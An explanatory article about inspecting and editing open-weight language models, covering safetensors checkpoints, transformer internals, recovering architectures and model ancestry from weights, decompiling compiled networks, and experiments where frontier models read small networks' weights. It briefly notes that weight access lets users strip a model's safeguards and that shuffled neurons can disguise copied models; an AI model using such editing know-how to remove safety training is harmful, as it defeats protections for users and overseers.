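# Changing the Internals of AI Models When Only Their Weights Are Available

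## What does it mean to have only a model's weights?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The program is fairly short. Most of the differences in behavior between models come from their weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. Some developers keep these numbers on their own servers and sell only the model's answers. Others post them online, where anyone can download them, run the model, look inside it and change it. A model released this way is called an open-weight model.

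Developers who release a model's weights often disclose little about the text they trained it on or the methods they used, so anyone who wants to explain the model's behaviour has to work backwards from the weights. Researchers can often locate parts of a model that contribute to a behaviour, and can sometimes change those parts without retraining the whole model. Understanding their methods requires some idea of what the weight files contain and how a model uses the weights when it runs.

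### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is the file or set of files that holds a model's weights as they were at one moment. Hugging Face, a company that runs a popular site for sharing models, designed a common format for these files called safetensors. A safetensors file holds tensors (lists and grids of numbers) and a short index. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the format has no executable content, so loading a file cannot run hidden code.

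According to the specification on docs.rs, the first eight bytes give the length of the index, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* includes an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It shows a tensor named `h.10.ln_1.weight`, which contains 768 numbers at four bytes each, or 3,072 bytes in total. Someone who knows the field's naming habits will recognise it as part of a normalisation step in block 10. But the entry doesn't specify what the model does with those numbers. Separate code defines that, and developers normally publish it alongside the weights. If they leave some of it out, outsiders have to reconstruct the structure themselves.

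Even the number of weights in a model can be hard to determine. Amazon (2026) released Ergo, a model for software engineering and other long tasks, on December 1. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives its size as 1.1 trillion parameters (another word for weights), but Amazon's download page on Hugging Face shows an automatic count of 598 billion. The counts probably differ because the default version stores most weights as 4-bit numbers, two to a byte, and the automatic count treats each pair as one weight.

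### What developers leave out

A model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, is the best-documented detail in model cards, the descriptions that accompany downloads on Hugging Face. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers 100 model cards, and more than 90 of them included the architecture.

Developers who release a model's weights usually disclose little about pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 releases on 24 points of disclosure about this stage. The 27 releases in its open-weight group averaged 5.19 points, and none got above 10. The scoring is strict, since a partial answer counts as zero. Of those 27, 23 gave the size of the training text, but only five met the standard for explaining how the developer acquired it, and only two met the standard for describing its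 mix of languages. None gave access to the training code. Later releases don't reliably disclose more than earlier ones. In 24 comparisons between neighbouring releases of the same family, disclosure fell in 11 and rose in six. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) provides a cruder measure for the whole of Hugging Face, where 7.1% of 1.92 million models name a training dataset in their metadata.

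After pretraining comes post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Islam and Zaman left this stage out of their count. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the cards of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Nearly every model had a card, but in the safety sections developers often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any failure they had observed. They also rarely disclosed whether they had trained the model on another model's outputs, so a user cannot tell where a habit or a style of refusal came from. A model's download count had almost no relation to how much its card covered.

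### Open weights and open source

For ordinary software, "open source" means that anyone may inspect, change and redistribute the source code. A model has more components than source code, and people have argued for years over which of them a developer must publish to call the model open source. In May the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) adopted a non-binding scale with four grades. The highest grade, "open source AI with open data", requires the weights, the code for running and training the model, and the full training data. "Open source AI" allows gaps in the data where sharing is legally or technically impossible, provided the developer describes what is missing. "Open weights AI" requires only the weights and the code for running the model, under a licence without restrictions on use. "Weights available AI" has the same components under a more restrictive licence.

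People use these terms loosely. Amazon, for example, calls Ergo a "fully open-weights model". Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that its licence lets users run, modify and redistribute the model subject to an acceptable use policy, which would put it in the G7's lowest grade. This hardly matters for inspecting and editing models, since the files are the same under either kind of licence. Common usage also ignores the distinction and counts any model with downloadable weights as open-weight.

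K2-Horizon is a current open-source release of six models from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. Xing (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, says the institute published the weights, the pretraining data, the training code and logs, and intermediate checkpoints from every stage of training. The complete package came some time after the announcement. Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, noted on September 4, a day after the launch, that the promised training data were still missing.

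Releases like this are rare among the strongest models. In *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* (2026), the analyst firm RedMonk sorted 40 downloadable models by the G7's grades. Half were open weights, half were weights available, and none was open source. The June count predates K2-Horizon and omits some fully open models because RedMonk judged them uncompetitive.

Having only a model's weights limits what outsiders can find out about it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data and checkpoints of its Olmo models, and its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists research that depended on them. In one case, researchers used them to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress. In another, which Ai2 described in September, the interpretability company Goodfire traced an unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. An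 investigator with only the weights can perhaps find where in the network a behaviour arises, but has no training examples to trace it to.

### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and their arithmetic is simpler than their size suggests. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) describes this arithmetic for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model with 1.54 billion weights.

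The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 151,936. Each token has its own row in a table called the embedding matrix, and that row, a list of 1,536 numbers, is the token's starting vector. From here on the vector is the token's residual stream. It passes through 28 blocks, each with an attention part and an MLP part. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a correction from it and adds the correction on:

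$$h \to h + f(h)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream and $f$ stands for everything the part does, including a normalisation step that rescales the vector first. (In the attention part, $f$ also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens.)

Attention moves information from one token to another. This model has 12 attention heads in each block. For the current token, a head computes a short vector called a query. For that token and every earlier one, it computes a key, which it compares with the query, and a value, which carries the information to pass along. The head turns the comparisons into proportions that sum to one and averages the values in those proportions. An output matrix then turns the result into a vector of 1,536 numbers, which the block adds to the current token's stream. In the sentence "The capital of France is", a head might bring information from "France" to the final token, where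 the model uses it to predict "Paris".

The MLP layer works on each token separately. In this model it has 8,960 neurons per block, and its whole output is a sum over them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{8960} a_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $x$ is the residual stream after normalisation. The number $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, which depends on the input. The vector $d_i$ is a column of a weight matrix and is the same for every prompt. So a neuron can only add multiples of one fixed vector to the stream, and the input determines the multiple. Suppose the stream had three numbers instead of 1,536 and a neuron's vector was (2, 0, −1). With an activation of 0.5, the neuron would add (1, 0, −0.5). A negative activation would reverse the direction of the added vector. The model has 250,880 neurons across its 28 blocks, and they account for about three quarters of its weights.

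After the last block, the model normalises the stream once more and compares it with a vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each comparison gives a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because every token becomes input for the ones after it, a small intervention that changes one token can alter the rest of the answer.

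The additions make a transformer convenient to take apart. The final vector is the starting vector plus 28 contributions from attention and 28 from the MLP layers, so a researcher can look at each contribution separately or leave one out. However, later parts compute their contributions from whatever earlier parts have added, so removing one contribution also changes many of those that follow.

### Reading, running and computing gradients

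Someone who downloads a checkpoint can use it at three levels, and each asks more of their hardware and their knowledge of the model.

Reading the weights takes little more than disk space. Even without the code to run the model, a program can load one matrix at a time and measure it or compare it with the same matrix in another checkpoint.

Running the model requires that code and enough memory to hold the weights. Mint says Ergo needs at least four Nvidia GB300 processors for the 4-bit version and at least 16 for the 16-bit version. The user can then record every activation during a forward pass (one run from input to output) and overwrite any of them. Customers of a closed model, by contrast, normally see only the text it returns.

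Researchers who have the weights can also compute gradients. A gradient measures how much a chosen result, such as the logit of a wrong answer, would shift if a given weight or activation changed very slightly. Without gradients, testing each of the small Qwen model's 250,880 neurons on a prompt would take 250,880 separate runs. One backward pass, which works through the network from output to input, estimates the effects of all of them at once. This requires extra memory, because the software has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass, and a full set of gradients for the weights takes about as much room as the weights themselves. The estimates hold only for small changes, so researchers still need to run the model to confirm the effect of a larger one, such as switching a neuron off completely.

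### Temporary and permanent changes

A temporary change acts on activations while the model runs. The user attaches code that, for example, adds a vector $v$ to the residual stream after block 15, so that $h \to h + v$. Steering vectors, which strengthen or weaken a general tendency, work this way. The checkpoint on disk doesn't change, so the model behaves as before once the user removes the code.

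A permanent change replaces the weights $W$ with $W + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is zero almost everywhere if the edit is small. The user saves the result as a new checkpoint, which needs no extra code to run, and everyone who copies it gets the change.

Editing the weights and changing activations during a run can have the same effect. Setting a neuron's activation to zero during a run does exactly what setting its vector $d_i$ to zero in the file does. Koltcov and colleagues point out that editing $d_i$ amounts to installing a steering vector that acts only when the neuron is active. A temporary change gives the user more control, because they can apply it to one prompt at half strength and then drop it. An edit to the file affects every prompt that activates the neuron, including prompts that nobody thought to test.

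The simplest of several reasons people make such changes is to fix a mistake. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose assistant recommends a rival's similarly named product 1% of the time. IBM's tool vLLM-Hook is meant to find the connections behind the error and correct it while the model runs, at "almost no additional cost" according to one of its developers. IBM gives no success rate.

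Others want to understand a mechanism inside the model. A neuron that is active whenever a model discusses France may have no effect on its answers about France. Switching the neuron off and checking whether the answers change is a much better test than observing when it is active. Some researchers use the same techniques to check downloaded models for hidden changes, since anyone can modify a model and post it again.

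Editing a model directly also avoids the cost of retraining it. Four of the K2-Horizon models were trained on 22 trillion tokens of text, and few organisations could repeat that even if they had the data. For most open-weight models, outsiders don't have the data. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples, is much cheaper, but someone has to collect the examples, and the training may change behaviour that nobody meant to change. A direct edit is appealing because it might change one thing and leave the rest alone. Access to the weights also lets users remove a model's safeguards, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports.

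## How much of an undocumented architecture can be recovered from the files?

Outsiders can usually recover most of a model's architecture, often by reading it from a text file. Most downloads include one, usually named `config.json`, that lists the model's dimensions. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) analyses these files for 317,133 models and calls them a structural blueprint. Hugging Face's Transformers library builds an empty network from the file, then loads the weights into it. In the paper's example, a small chatbot, the file lists 12 blocks, 12 attention heads, a width of 768, a vocabulary of 50,257 and a constant of 0.00001 for the normalisation steps. If the file is missing or wrong, the library often can't load the model, and the user has to work out the structure from the weights.

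### Names, shapes and counts

Suppose the configuration file for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the small mathematics model from the previous section, were missing. The index of the weight file would still contain names such as `model.layers.27.mlp.down_proj.weight`. Layers are numbered from 0 and the highest number is 27, so the model has 28 blocks. The embedding matrix has 151,936 rows and 1,536 columns, which are the vocabulary size and the width of the residual stream. The other shapes follow from the dimensions that Koltcov and colleagues list, and multiplying each shape's dimensions gives the number of weights in each part.

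| Part | Shapes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 151,936 × 1,536 | 233 million |
| Attention, 28 blocks | queries and output 1,536 × 1,536 each; keys and values 256 × 1,536 each | 154 million |
| MLP, 28 blocks | three matrices of 1,536 × 8,960 | 1,156 million |

The MLP layers have 3 × 1,536 × 8,960 × 28 weights, or about 1.16 billion. A few small vectors add about 0.1 million, bringing the model's total to the published 1.54 billion. The index lists no separate matrix for scoring the next token, so the model must use the embedding matrix for that too. A separate matrix would have brought the total to 1.78 billion.

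Shapes leave some questions open. The key matrix produces 256 numbers per token, which could be two heads of 128 or four heads of 64. (It is two, and the 12 query heads share them.) Two of the three MLP matrices, called gate and up, have the same shape but different roles. For neuron $i$, with rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ in these matrices, the activation is

$$a_i(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

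where SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. If someone stripped the names from the file, nothing about the shapes would show which matrix was which.

The position-encoding constant leaves no tensor at all. Like most current language models, this one represents word order with RoPE (rotary position embedding), which splits every query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair. At position $p$ in the text, pair $j$ turns by the angle

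$$p\,\theta^{-2j/128}, \qquad j = 0, 1, \dots, 63$$

Here $\theta$ is 10,000. The code computes the angles while the model runs, so the developers had no need to store them with the weights. They also had no need to store the choice of SiLU or the normalisation constant.

### Testing a guess by its loss

An investigator can settle many of these questions by trying each plausible structure on ordinary text and seeing how well the model predicts it. The usual measure is the loss, averaged over $N$ tokens:

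$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave equal probability to all 151,936 tokens would have a loss of about 11.9. Researchers also report $e^L$, called perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Code that treats two key heads as four would compare the wrong parts of queries and keys, so its loss should be clearly higher. Only a few head sizes are plausible, and the test needs no training data.

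Park (2026), in *I Dropped a Neural Net*, solved a much harder version of this problem, a puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street. The firm had split a network into 97 unlabelled matrices. From their shapes, 48 were input matrices and 48 were output matrices for 48 residual blocks, and one was the final layer. That left about $10^{122}$ ways to pair and order them. To find the pairs, Park multiplied every output matrix by every input matrix and computed

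$$\frac{|\mathrm{tr}(M)|}{\lVert M \rVert_F}, \qquad M = W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}}$$

which compares the sum of the diagonal entries with the overall size of the product. Correct pairs scored at least 1.76 and wrong pairs at most 0.58. For the order, Park sorted the blocks by the size of their output matrices and then swapped neighbours whenever a swap reduced the prediction error. After 72 swaps the error was zero.

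The pairing step also works on language models. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) recovered every MLP pair in six model families, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The reason it works is less clear. Park derived the pattern from the assumption that training keeps signals stable as they pass through a block, but Thakur and Khoury found that trained GPT-2 models fit that assumption 5 to 12 times worse than untrained ones. They suspect instead that training adjusts a block's two matrices together, a mechanism they consider plausible but unproven.

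Park also had 10,000 inputs with the original network's predictions, which most investigators lack, so an error of zero confirmed the answer. An ordinary download may not include any record of what the model should output. A low loss then shows only that a structure is close, and some mistakes barely affect the loss. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish text model whose developers had set $\theta$ to 160,000. When they ran the same weights with 10,000, accuracy on a paraphrase test fell only from 71.5% to 70.6%. The test passages had at most 128 tokens, and errors in the angles grow with the distance between tokens, so longer text would be a better test.

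Comparing two programs doesn't reveal a mistake they share. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes an example with a Llama-3.1 8B model. The evaluation code and the reference code both left out an adjustment that the training code made to RoPE for long texts, so they matched each other but not the model as trained. After correcting this, the team required exact agreement on passages of 8,192 tokens and checked that a late checkpoint predicted text clearly better than an early one.

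### Different weights, same model

Other differences can't affect the loss because they don't change what the model computes. The MLP adds up its neurons' contributions, so their order doesn't matter. Shuffling the 8,960 neurons in a block gives the same output, as long as each neuron's rows in the gate and up matrices move together with its column in the down matrix. The number of possible orders for one block has more than 31,000 digits.

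Neurons can also change scale. If $u_i$ doubles, the activation $a_i$ doubles too, and halving the neuron's output vector $d_i$ cancels the change. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, group all the weight settings that compute the same function into one equivalence class. Attention has similar freedoms, which *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) summarises. Heads can trade places, and the numbers inside a value vector can be mixed together if the output matrix undoes the mixing. (The stored numbers agree exactly only in exact arithmetic. On a real computer, rounding can cause tiny differences.)

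A weight's index has no meaning of its own. "Neuron 4,031 in block 15" identifies a neuron in one checkpoint, and usually the same neuron in models fine-tuned from it, since fine-tuning doesn't normally reorder neurons. In a separately trained model, the neuron with that number probably does something unrelated, even if every matrix has the same shape, so an edit written as a list of positions can't simply be copied from one model to the other.

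Reordering also happens in practice. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that the usual converter to GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, rearranges the query and key rows of Llama-type models. After they reversed this, sampled weights from a compressed copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

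### Finding a model's ancestors

If an undocumented model descends from a documented one, it has probably inherited the parent's head sizes and other settings. Later training can change these settings, as it did with $\theta$ in the Turkish model, so they still need testing. But developers often don't name the parent. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) estimates that over 60% of the family relationships on Hugging Face are unknown. Matching shapes don't establish descent, since OpenLLaMA has the same shapes as Meta's Llama, but its developers trained it independently.

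*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) reconstructed family trees of models from their weights alone. The method first measures the distance between the weights of each pair of models, since a model's weights usually stay close to those of the model it came from. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which adds a low-rank matrix (a sum of a few rank-one matrices) to each chosen layer. For those models, the method uses the rank of the difference between two checkpoints as the distance.

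Distance can't show which model came first, so the method also computes the kurtosis of the weights $w$ in each layer:

$$\frac{E[(w-\mu)^4]}{\left(E[(w-\mu)^2]\right)^2}$$

where $\mu$ is their mean. This number is high when a few weights lie far from the rest. Horwitz and colleagues found that it rises while a model learns from broad data and falls during specialised fine-tuning, almost without exception. Among fine-tuned models the parent should therefore have the higher value. An algorithm then finds the tree that best fits both the distances and the directions.

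The method was tested on groups of 105 image models, each group descended from five unrelated ancestors. A link between two models counted as correct only if the method also identified which was the parent. Accuracy was 100% for LoRA models with varied ranks, 96% for LoRA models with the same rank, and 94% for models with every weight fine-tuned. It fell to 83% when a group mixed LoRA and full fine-tuning. Outside the researchers' own collection, the method recovered all but one link among five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. It requires advance information about whether each model had broad or specialised training, and it assumes that each model has a single parent.

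Raw distances also fail if someone shuffles the neurons to disguise a copy. Thakur and Khoury avoid this by comparing the products $M$ from the pairing test. Each product is a sum over neurons, $M = \sum_i d_i u_i^\top$, where $u_i$ now stands for a neuron's input weights, so shuffling and matched rescaling leave it unchanged. They subtract the diagonal pattern that all trained models share and compare what remains. Among GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights, every descendant scored higher than every unrelated model. They also correctly classified three public models as descendants of Llama 2 and seven as sharing only its architecture. The score doesn't identify which of two related models is the parent.

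For everyday checks, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model with 7 billion weights. It identified the right parent for all 13 models in its main test and gave no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. Given a list of candidate parents, it can also estimate the proportions in a merged model, which is made by averaging several others. For Monarch-7B, whose creator published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29. No comparison of weights can detect distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's outputs, because the two have no weights in common.

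These methods are accurate enough to suggest a parent, though the tests are small and mostly involve models that nobody had tried to disguise. Knowing the parent also helps in finding hidden changes, which a later section covers.

### Models compiled into programs

Phones, cameras and other small devices often run models that aren't stored as safetensors files. Some devices use an interpreter, a general program that reads a description of the network from a file in a format such as Google's TFLite. These models are fairly easy to recover because the file contains both the structure and the weights.

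Google released its phone model Gemma 3n in a package of this kind. According to SourcePulse's *reverse-engineering-gemma-3n by antimatter15*, an outside developer unpacked it as a zip archive of TFLite parts and used language models to help interpret them. Even complete files can be misleading. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n* explains that the larger version contains a smaller working model, which Google trained at the same time. The weights' shapes reveal the larger model's size but not that part of it can run alone.

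Other devices use compilers such as TVM and Glow, which turn the whole network into machine code. Each layer becomes loops and memory addresses, with no names or shapes. *Decompiling x86 Deep Neural Network Executables* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) presents BTD, a decompiler that reverses this process. A trained classifier first predicts which operation each function in the program performs. BTD then runs the program on any valid input, even a meaningless image, and tracks where each function's output goes. Finally, it works through the machine code with symbols in place of numbers to get formulas that show the dimensions and where the weights are.

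BTD produced a correct model from 59 of 65 programs, and an experienced user could quickly fix three of the others. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, fewer than 0.1% of the recovered weights were wrong when the model was compiled with TVM, and none were wrong with Glow. One of BTD's failures came from TVM storing a layer's weights in an unusual order to make the program faster.

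BTD handles only programs for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. *DnD* (Wu, Kim and colleagues) covers two compilers and three processor types. It turns the code into mathematical formulas and matches them against known operations. It recovered three image models exactly, and another from a real microcontroller. *NeuroDeX* (2025) extended decompiling to compressed models and tested it on 96 programs. It identified 99.2% of operations in TVM programs and 97.6% in Glow programs.

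These results come mainly from image classifiers, which are far smaller than current language models. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues covered graphics processors or specialised AI chips, partly because the basic tools for reading their machine code were missing. DnD also assumes that nobody has deliberately scrambled the program.

### Reused layers and experts

Some architectures make it harder to predict what changing a weight will do. In a model that runs the same block several times during one forward pass, the file contains one copy of the block and the code sets the number of repeats. An investigator can use the loss test to look for the right number. But editing the block changes every repeat, including ones that worked well before. A temporary change to an activation can be limited to the repeats the user specifies.

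Duplicating layers to make a model deeper causes the opposite problem, because each copy has its own weights. An edit to one copy doesn't change the other, so the old behaviour may survive there. *FNF* (2026) notes that SOLAR-10.7B was made by expanding Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no parent for SOLAR because the two models' layer counts differ.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a block with several smaller ones, called experts. A router, which is a small matrix, scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs in proportion to the scores. The file shows how many experts there are, but not how many the model uses at a time. An edit to one expert affects only the tokens the router sends to it, so a test prompt may never use the edited expert. A small change earlier in the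 network can also send a token to different experts, which may change the output abruptly in a way that gradients don't predict.

When an expert is removed, the remaining experts can either keep their old mixing weights or have them scaled up to fill the gap. The choice should follow the rule the model used in training, which again isn't recorded in any tensor. *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation* (2026) measured the effect of switching off randomly chosen experts in OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model. Perplexity rose from 10.9 to between 18 and 19, and to at least 85 when twice as many were switched off.

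## What can be learned from weights without running the model?

A model's weights and architecture determine its output for every possible input. Running the model shows only how it behaves on the prompts someone tries, so behaviour that depends on one rare phrase can easily stay hidden. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) asks why researchers don't simply train a program to turn weights into explanations. Such a program would need no example inputs.

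Weights in the middle of a network are hard to read because the order of the neurons there is arbitrary, as explained in the previous section. But inputs and outputs have fixed positions, so an image classifier's first input is always the same pixel and its first output is always the same class. Most successful attempts to read weights so far have either used statistics that ignore the order of the neurons or stayed close to the input and output.

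### Statistics of whole matrices

Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The $u_i$ and $v_i$ are vectors of length one. The number $\sigma_i$, a singular value, is the factor by which the matrix scales the part of its input that lies along $v_i$. Swapping rows or columns rearranges the entries of the vectors but does not change the singular values. The full set of singular values is the matrix's spectrum.

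*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the tool WeightWatcher uses spectral properties of the weights to predict trends in how well networks handle new data, without training or test data. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which Unterthiner and colleagues used simpler weight statistics to predict the accuracy of small networks, accounting for at least 98% of the variation. It is unknown whether this works as well at the size of current language models.

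A network's spectrum of singular values may help to tell whether the network is good, but it can't show what the network is good at. If someone swapped the "cat" and "truck" outputs of an image classifier, it would label cats as trucks, but every singular value would stay the same.

### Naming a game from its weights

General-purpose language models can extract more specific information from weights. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2, 2026) introduced the term "weight-space programming" for using such a model to read, edit or write another network's weights. Its best-known result, covered in a later section, is a repair to the small language model Qwen3.5-0.8B.

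In the simplest reading experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received the weights of a small game-playing network as text and had to name the game without tools or any way to run the network. It recognised Breakout from 17,253 weights with 99% confidence. Honnibal's (2026) table of results in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* shows that Astra named all four games and the shapes that three small image generators had learned to draw. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, cautions that some experiments in the report by Takehi and colleagues rest on only three or four correct answers, but credits them with releasing complete logs.

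The layout of the inputs explains much of this success. Each network receives a 10 × 10 board through five channels, which the prompt labels as the agent (the piece the player controls), moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. Each of these 500 inputs connects to 32 units in the first layer, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights belong to a known square and a known kind of object. The other 1,253 are exactly enough for a second layer of 32 units, five possible moves and all the biases (constants that each unit adds to its sum).

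Training turns the 16,000 weights into a map of the board. Unit $k$ computes a weighted sum $z_k$ of the inputs $x_j$, and training adjusts each weight according to its gradient:

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_{j=1}^{500} w_{kj}\,x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{kj}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\,x_j$$

If a kind of object never appears on a square, $x_j$ is always zero, so the gradient is also zero and the weight keeps its small starting value. In Breakout, the paddle moves only along the bottom row, so the agent channel has large weights there and small ones everywhere else.

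Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, made this map visible with three lines of Python. For each input, the code combines the 32 weights into one number:

$$n_j = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{32} w_{kj}^2}$$

The order of the units doesn't affect the sum. In a heatmap of these numbers, Breakout's paddle appears as a row at the bottom, and Pac-Man's maze is recognizable. Goedecke thinks a person could name at least three of the four games from the pictures. One reader on Hacker News disagreed, and Goedecke didn't test this on volunteers, but adding up squares clearly recovers the information. Astra apparently did this without a calculator. Goedecke calls this superhuman mental mathematics, which is different from superhuman research.

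How Astra does it is unclear. Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, converted a picture of a playing card into a plain list of colour values and gave Astra no hint of what it was or how wide it was. Astra guessed the jack of spades, and did so again when they changed the width to an unusual 94 pixels. This was only one card, but it suggests that Astra can find a two-dimensional pattern in a long list of numbers, which is what reading these networks requires.

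### Shuffled weights and new games

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment during a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute. They showed each model the four game networks several times. As a control, they shuffled the weights within each matrix, which preserves the numbers but destroys their arrangement.

| Model | Correct game, original weights | Correct game, shuffled weights |
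|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 of 12 | at chance |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 12 | at chance |
| Kimi-K3 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50 of 132 | 17 of 116 |

*Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reported success with the same Qwen model. In Goworek and colleagues' larger sample, the model got some information from the weights but was wrong about most networks. A newer Kimi model, K3.1-Pro, got 11 of 12 right. The skill is recent even at the leading labs. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from late 2025, answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks.

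The shuffled control rules out guessing from the prompt alone. But it also erases the map, so it can't show whether a model understands anything beyond the map. To test that, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games not in the original experiment and asked Astra about each one three times.

One game was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine holes and the player hits one by staying still. Astra found the nine holes in every run, noted that some held something dangerous, and named the game. But it wrongly inferred that the player collects moles by stepping on them and avoids staying still. Astra does seem to have read the layout from the weights rather than recalled it, because an earlier network with much less training had learned to use only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six.

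In another game the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described the player moving down past moving hazards to a moving target on the bottom row. It did not identify that the ship fires the hazards, and it called the game Frogger in all three runs. The third game keeps the player on the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire shots. In one run Astra worked this out by reasoning that if the player never leaves the row but those two moves have strong, specialised weights, they must do something else. It gave this inference 64% confidence. It missed this in the other two runs.

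These errors make sense because a game-playing network computes which move to choose on a given board, while the game's code determines the move's consequences. The weights hold only indirect evidence of those consequences.

### Image classifiers

Ahmed's networks have no such map. They are convolutional image classifiers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture, so their first-layer weights don't correspond to particular places in it. Ahmed gave Opus 5.5 all the weights, about 125,000 per network, and asked what images the networks had been trained on. The prompt named the colour channels but not the classes, and Opus 5.5 had no tools. Ahmed ran most conditions only once.

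Opus 5.5 was good at arithmetic on individual layers. The networks store a running average of how much each channel's activations vary. PyTorch, the software Ahmed used, starts each average at 1 and at every training update adds 90% of the old value to 10% of the new measurement. After three updates, a channel with almost no variation should have a value near $0.9^3 = 0.729$. From values like this, Opus 5.5 correctly inferred that the networks Ahmed had stopped training that early had received about three updates.

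Opus 5.5 reasoned similarly about a network trained on KMNIST, a collection of greyscale Japanese characters. Ahmed had copied each image into the red, green and blue channels, so matching weights in the three channels received identical updates, and any difference between them must have existed before training. PyTorch draws these starting weights from between $-1/\sqrt{27}$ and $1/\sqrt{27}$, which limits the difference to 0.385. Opus 5.5 found no difference above this limit, so it ruled out colour images. It was right, but the evidence was weaker than it looked, because two networks trained on colour photos also stayed below the limit. Opus 5.5 then named the wrong greyscale dataset, the handwritten digits of MNIST, with at least 80% confidence.

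Its other guesses also tended towards famous datasets. It labelled all three networks trained on fast-food photos as CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Those networks were only 53% to 58% accurate, so there may have been little to find. But low accuracy doesn't explain why it also labelled a satellite-photo classifier with 99.57% accuracy as CIFAR-10, with 70% confidence. It found a greenish feature that favoured output 4 and labelled that output "frog", when the correct class was trees.

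Ahmed's most informative control changed the order of the outputs. CIFAR-10 normally has vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the other six, and the two groups are visible in the last layer's weights. Ahmed moved the vehicles to 2, 4, 5 and 7, and the network was just as accurate once the labels were renumbered. Opus 5.5 found the vehicle group at its new positions but reported that the outputs were in the standard order, and it misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. It had read the grouping from the weights but supplied the class names from memory. Even with fully shuffled weights, it guessed CIFAR-10, although its confidence fell from 90% to 45%.

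Opus 5.5 reported that it read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle. It could hardly have done more, because processing one image in Ahmed's standard network takes about 2.9 million multiplications, and Opus 5.5 can write at most 128,000 tokens in a reply. Ahmed suggests repeating the test with Python to find out whether the arithmetic is the obstacle.

### Turning a network back into a program

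Some networks are simple enough to trace all the way through. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Opus 5.5 separately to translate a Breakout network into Python. Astra had written the network from the game's source code, without training. Both could analyse the weights with code, but had instructions not to run any layer of the network or simulate the game.

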